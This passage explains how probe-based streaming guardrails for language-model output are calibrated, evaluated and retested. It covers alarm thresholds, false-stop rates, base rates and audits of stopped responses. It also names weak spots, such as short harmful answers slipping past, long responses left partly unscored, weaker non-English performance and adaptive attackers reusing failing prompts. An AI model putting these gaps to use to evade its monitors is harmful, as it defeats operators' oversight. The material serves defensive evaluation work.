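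HaloGuard 2.0, the text-based guardrail of Lenin and colleagues, combines both kinds of rule. It raises an alarm if one token scores at least 0.975 or two consecutive tokens score at least 0.70, and it never withdraws an alarm. The first condition is for very short harmful answers, and the second is for responses that drift gradually into harm. Lenin and colleagues rejected rules that require long runs of high scores, which cannot catch a harmful answer of one to three tokens. Benchmarks contain few answers that short, so this weakness barely affects overall benchmark scores. But the multilingual version requires three consecutive scores of at least 0.675, so it misses every harmful answer shorter than three tokens.

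These thresholds can't be read as probabilities of an unsafe ending. Under the cost rule, a threshold of 0.975 would mean that a wrong stop is 39 times as bad as a missed harm. Lenin and colleagues chose both values by searching for the best F1 on the benchmarks. When they chose the rule on half of each benchmark and tested it on the other half, the average F1 fell from 83.6 to 83.3, so the search caused little overfitting to those benchmarks.

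How many more alarms a monitor misses when it requires a longer run of high-scoring tokens depends on its design. *PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents several versions of a probe-based guardrail from Alibaba. One keeps running averages of earlier hidden states, and another reads each token separately. Among responses that the version with running averages flagged on the S-Eval benchmark, about 93% had at least 50 consecutive tokens with scores above 0.5. For the version that reads each token separately, the share was 60 to 69%. The measurement doesn't separate correct alarms from false ones, so it can't show whether requiring a run would remove more of the false ones.

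### When harm is rare

Suppose one prefix in 1,000 is risky. A monitor flags 90% of the risky prefixes and 1% of the others. Among 1,000,000 prefixes, it flags 900 risky ones and 9,990 others, so only about 8% of the flagged prefixes are risky.

Even those alarms flag prefixes that are risky but not certain to turn unsafe. If risky prefixes turn unsafe 43% of the time and the others almost never do, only 3.6% of the stopped responses would have become harmful. Stopping at every alarm would be worthwhile only if missing a harmful response were at least 27 times as bad as stopping a harmless one.

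SingProbe's 0.43 would probably be lower on live traffic. About 12% of rollouts in that test were unsafe. If the share in live use is 0.1%, and safe and unsafe rollouts have the same score distributions as in the test, the odds of an unsafe ending fall by a factor of about 136 at every score, and the rate in the highest-scoring group falls from 0.43 to about 0.006. The real drop may be smaller, because ordinary harmless chats should score lower than the test's safe prefixes, most of which came from harmful responses.

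The rate of false stops therefore matters more than almost any other number. The table shows published values of this rate for complete safe responses. The last column shows the share of alarms that would be correct if one response in 1,000 were harmful and the monitor caught 90% of harmful responses.

| Monitor | Safe responses tested | Wrongly flagged (%) | Alarms that are right (%, calculated) |
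|---|---|---|---|
| SingProbe, Ling-3.0-flash | Maths, code, science and general questions | 0.01 | 90 |
| SingProbe, Ling-3.0-tiny | Same questions | 0.04 | 69 |
| PGuard with running averages, Qwen3-8B | Alpaca (written instructions) | 0.21 | 30 |
| Same PGuard | WildChat (real user chats) | 4.43 | 2 |
| SentGuard | Five safety benchmarks | 7.41 | 1.2 |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | Six safety benchmarks | 14.3 | 0.6 |

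The rows can't be used to rank the monitors, because the test responses differ so much. The *SingProbe Technical Report* used mostly questions unrelated to safety, such as school mathematics, while the safety benchmarks contain many borderline answers. Real traffic is probably in between. Some of the flagged WildChat responses may also be harmful, since real users ask for all kinds of things.

Yu and colleagues use the most suitable definition of a false stop, which counts a safe response as wrongly flagged if the guard flags any of its prefixes. By this measure Llama Guard 3, which was built for complete responses, wrongly flagged 59% of the safe responses in one of their benchmarks. A monitor that works well on finished text can be unusable when run on every sentence.

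A second check can remove false alarms. In *PGuard*, sending flagged responses to a larger reasoning guard reduced the share of blocked Alpaca responses from 0.215% to 0.056%. A test with jailbreak prompts is less informative than it looks, because the reported percentages fit a set with only 22 unsafe responses. On that reading, the system caught 19 of them with or without the second check, and the only improvement on responses was one fewer false alarm.

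The second check on a forecast's alarm has to consider text that comes after the prefix. It could keep monitoring the response after the alarm, or judge a few sampled continuations before the user sees more text. A guard that judges only the text so far would cancel every correct alarm on a prefix that is still safe.

### What early interception measures

*PGuard* reports that 86.3% of detected unsafe responses triggered an alarm within the first 10% of their tokens, and 92.3% within the first 20%. To measure this, Lin and colleagues replayed unsafe responses from their benchmarks and recorded the first token at which the score crossed the threshold.

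These numbers show that the guardrail can stop unsafe responses early enough to avoid generating much of their text, but they are weak evidence that it forecasts harm. They leave out the unsafe responses that PGuard missed, and the study doesn't compare the timing of the alarms with the point where each response became unsafe. As with StreamGuard's timing results, a good detector of harm already in the text could do just as well, since the first 10% of a 300-token response is long enough to contain a sentence or two of harmful text.

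The study measures false stops separately, on harmless responses. The different versions flagged 2.3 to 2.8% of these, averaged over Alpaca and WildChat. But the timing analysis used a score at every token, while the classification tests used one at every tenth token. If the tests on harmless traffic also used every tenth token, as seems likely, a system with the reported timing would have more false stops than reported, because it would check ten times as often.

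Pairs of responses to the same prompt show more directly how often early alarms would stop safe responses. Lenin and colleagues tested an early version of HaloGuard 2.0 on 332 pairs, each with a safe response and one that turned harmful part-way through. The guard flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, both responses in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. In about three quarters of the pairs where it would have stopped the harmful response, it would also have stopped the safe one. A study of unsafe responses alone would have missed these false alarms and made the guard's early alarms look like excellent forecasts.

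### Endings that nobody sees

Once a guardrail stops a response, no one can see how it would have ended, just as a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. In the example with 1,000,000 prefixes, the operator would log 10,890 stops. Counting every stop as a prevented harm would give 12 times the number of risky prefixes actually caught.

The missing endings also distort later training. If the developer retrains the monitor only on responses that finished, the new data contain almost no high-scoring prefixes. Labeling the stopped responses as harmful instead trains the monitor to repeat its false alarms.

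Unlike the bank, the operator can find out what would have happened, by repeating the rollout test offline on a random sample of stopped prefixes. This requires storing the exact tokens, system prompt and sampling settings at every stop. With the numbers above, running eight rollouts on each of 400 stopped prefixes would estimate the 3.6% unsafe rate to within about 1.3 percentage points.

The sample contains users' private text, and the rollouts may contain material the guardrail is meant to block. Only a few named people should have access, on a separate system that records who opened what. The model should have no working tools there, since a continuation could use them to send a message or run a program. Once the judge's labels have been checked, the operator can delete the rollouts and keep only the scores and verdicts.

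Estimating missed harms requires a separate sample. In the example, the monitor let through 989,110 prefixes, of which 100 are risky, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain only about one risky prefix. Sampling heavily just below the threshold and lightly elsewhere is more efficient. Each case is then weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a case from a group sampled at 1 in 20 counts as 20 cases.

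### What can break the relationship

Probes don't transfer between models without further work. The *SingProbe Technical Report* describes separate adaptations for 29 base models, and *PGuard* requires choosing layers and training again for every model, even within one family. *PGuard*'s thresholds also vary widely between models. For text responses about drug crimes, the running-average version has a threshold of 0.38 on one Qwen model, 0.78 and 0.81 on two others, and 0.96 on a fourth.

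The old probe may be more likely to mislead on a fine-tuned model than on a completely new one. It often can't run on a new model because the hidden states have a different size, but it still runs on a fine-tuned version and gives plausible scores, even though the hidden states may have changed. Fine-tuning can also make a forecast wrong when detection still works. If the film site trains its chatbot to avoid spoilers, "in the last scene she" might lead to a spoiler in 5% of continuations instead of 60%. Text that names the murderer is still a spoiler, but every forecast based on the old behaviour would be too high.

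Sampling settings create a similar problem, because a probe gives a prefix the same score at every temperature, but how often its continuations turn unsafe can change with temperature.

Longer responses give both the model and the monitor more opportunities for error. If 1% of safe 200-token responses trigger a false stop, and the chance per token stays the same, nearly 10% of safe 2,000-token responses will trigger one. Some monitors also have a limit on how much text they can score at once. HaloGuard 2.0 was trained on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, and for longer responses it scores one stretch at the beginning and one at the end, which leaves the middle of a very long response unscored.

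A change of users or language can matter as much as a change of model. The same version of PGuard, with the same thresholds, flagged 21 times as many responses on WildChat as on Alpaca. The multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 missed 4.6% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 4.7% of safe ones in English, compared with 22.2% and 12.8% in Hindi. The benchmark has the same conversations in every language, so the gap can't come from a difference in topics.

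A rollout test measures how well the score works on average over a sample of prompts, but people who deliberately try to mislead the monitor look for prompts on which it fails. If the score fails on one prompt in 1,000, ordinary users will rarely notice, but an attacker who finds such a prompt can use it repeatedly. *PGuard* acknowledges that its tests with fixed collections of jailbreak prompts don't establish robustness against attackers who adapt. Lenin and colleagues have testers attack their system every week, with both the prompt and response guards active, and record which guard should have stopped each successful attack.

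### When to test again

An operator rarely has to repeat the whole test after the system changes. The table shows which parts they have to repeat for a probe-based monitor.

| Change | Prefixes | Scores | Rollouts and verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New base model | Collect new ones | Retrain the probe, then score | Repeat both |
| Fine-tuning or new system prompt | Keep, and add some from the new version | Repeat | Repeat both |
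| New temperature or length limit | Keep, and add some under the new settings | Keep for old prefixes | Repeat both |
| New language or group of users | Collect new ones | Score the new prefixes | Sample and judge for the new prefixes |
| New version of the monitor | Keep | Repeat | Keep both |
| New policy or judge | Check again that they are safe | Keep | Keep the rollouts, judge them again |

A new base model or a new group of users calls for the full test before release. For smaller changes, a reasonable first check is to run eight rollouts from each of 200 fixed prefixes whose scores span the full range. If the noise is similar to that in Huang and colleagues' data, this check would usually detect a change of three percentage points in the average unsafe rate, provided the change is about the same for all prefixes. If the average rate has changed by more than that, or if prefixes with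 higher scores no longer have higher unsafe rates, the full test should follow.

An operator can also run a new monitor for a week or two without letting it stop any responses, while the old guardrail stays on. The operator then sees the endings of all responses that the new monitor would have stopped but the old guardrail did not.

After release, the operator should sample stopped prefixes in the first week and then every month, even if the system hasn't changed, because users' requests change. The prefixes that score just above the threshold matter most. If their unsafe rate has fallen below the level that justifies stopping, the operator should raise the threshold.
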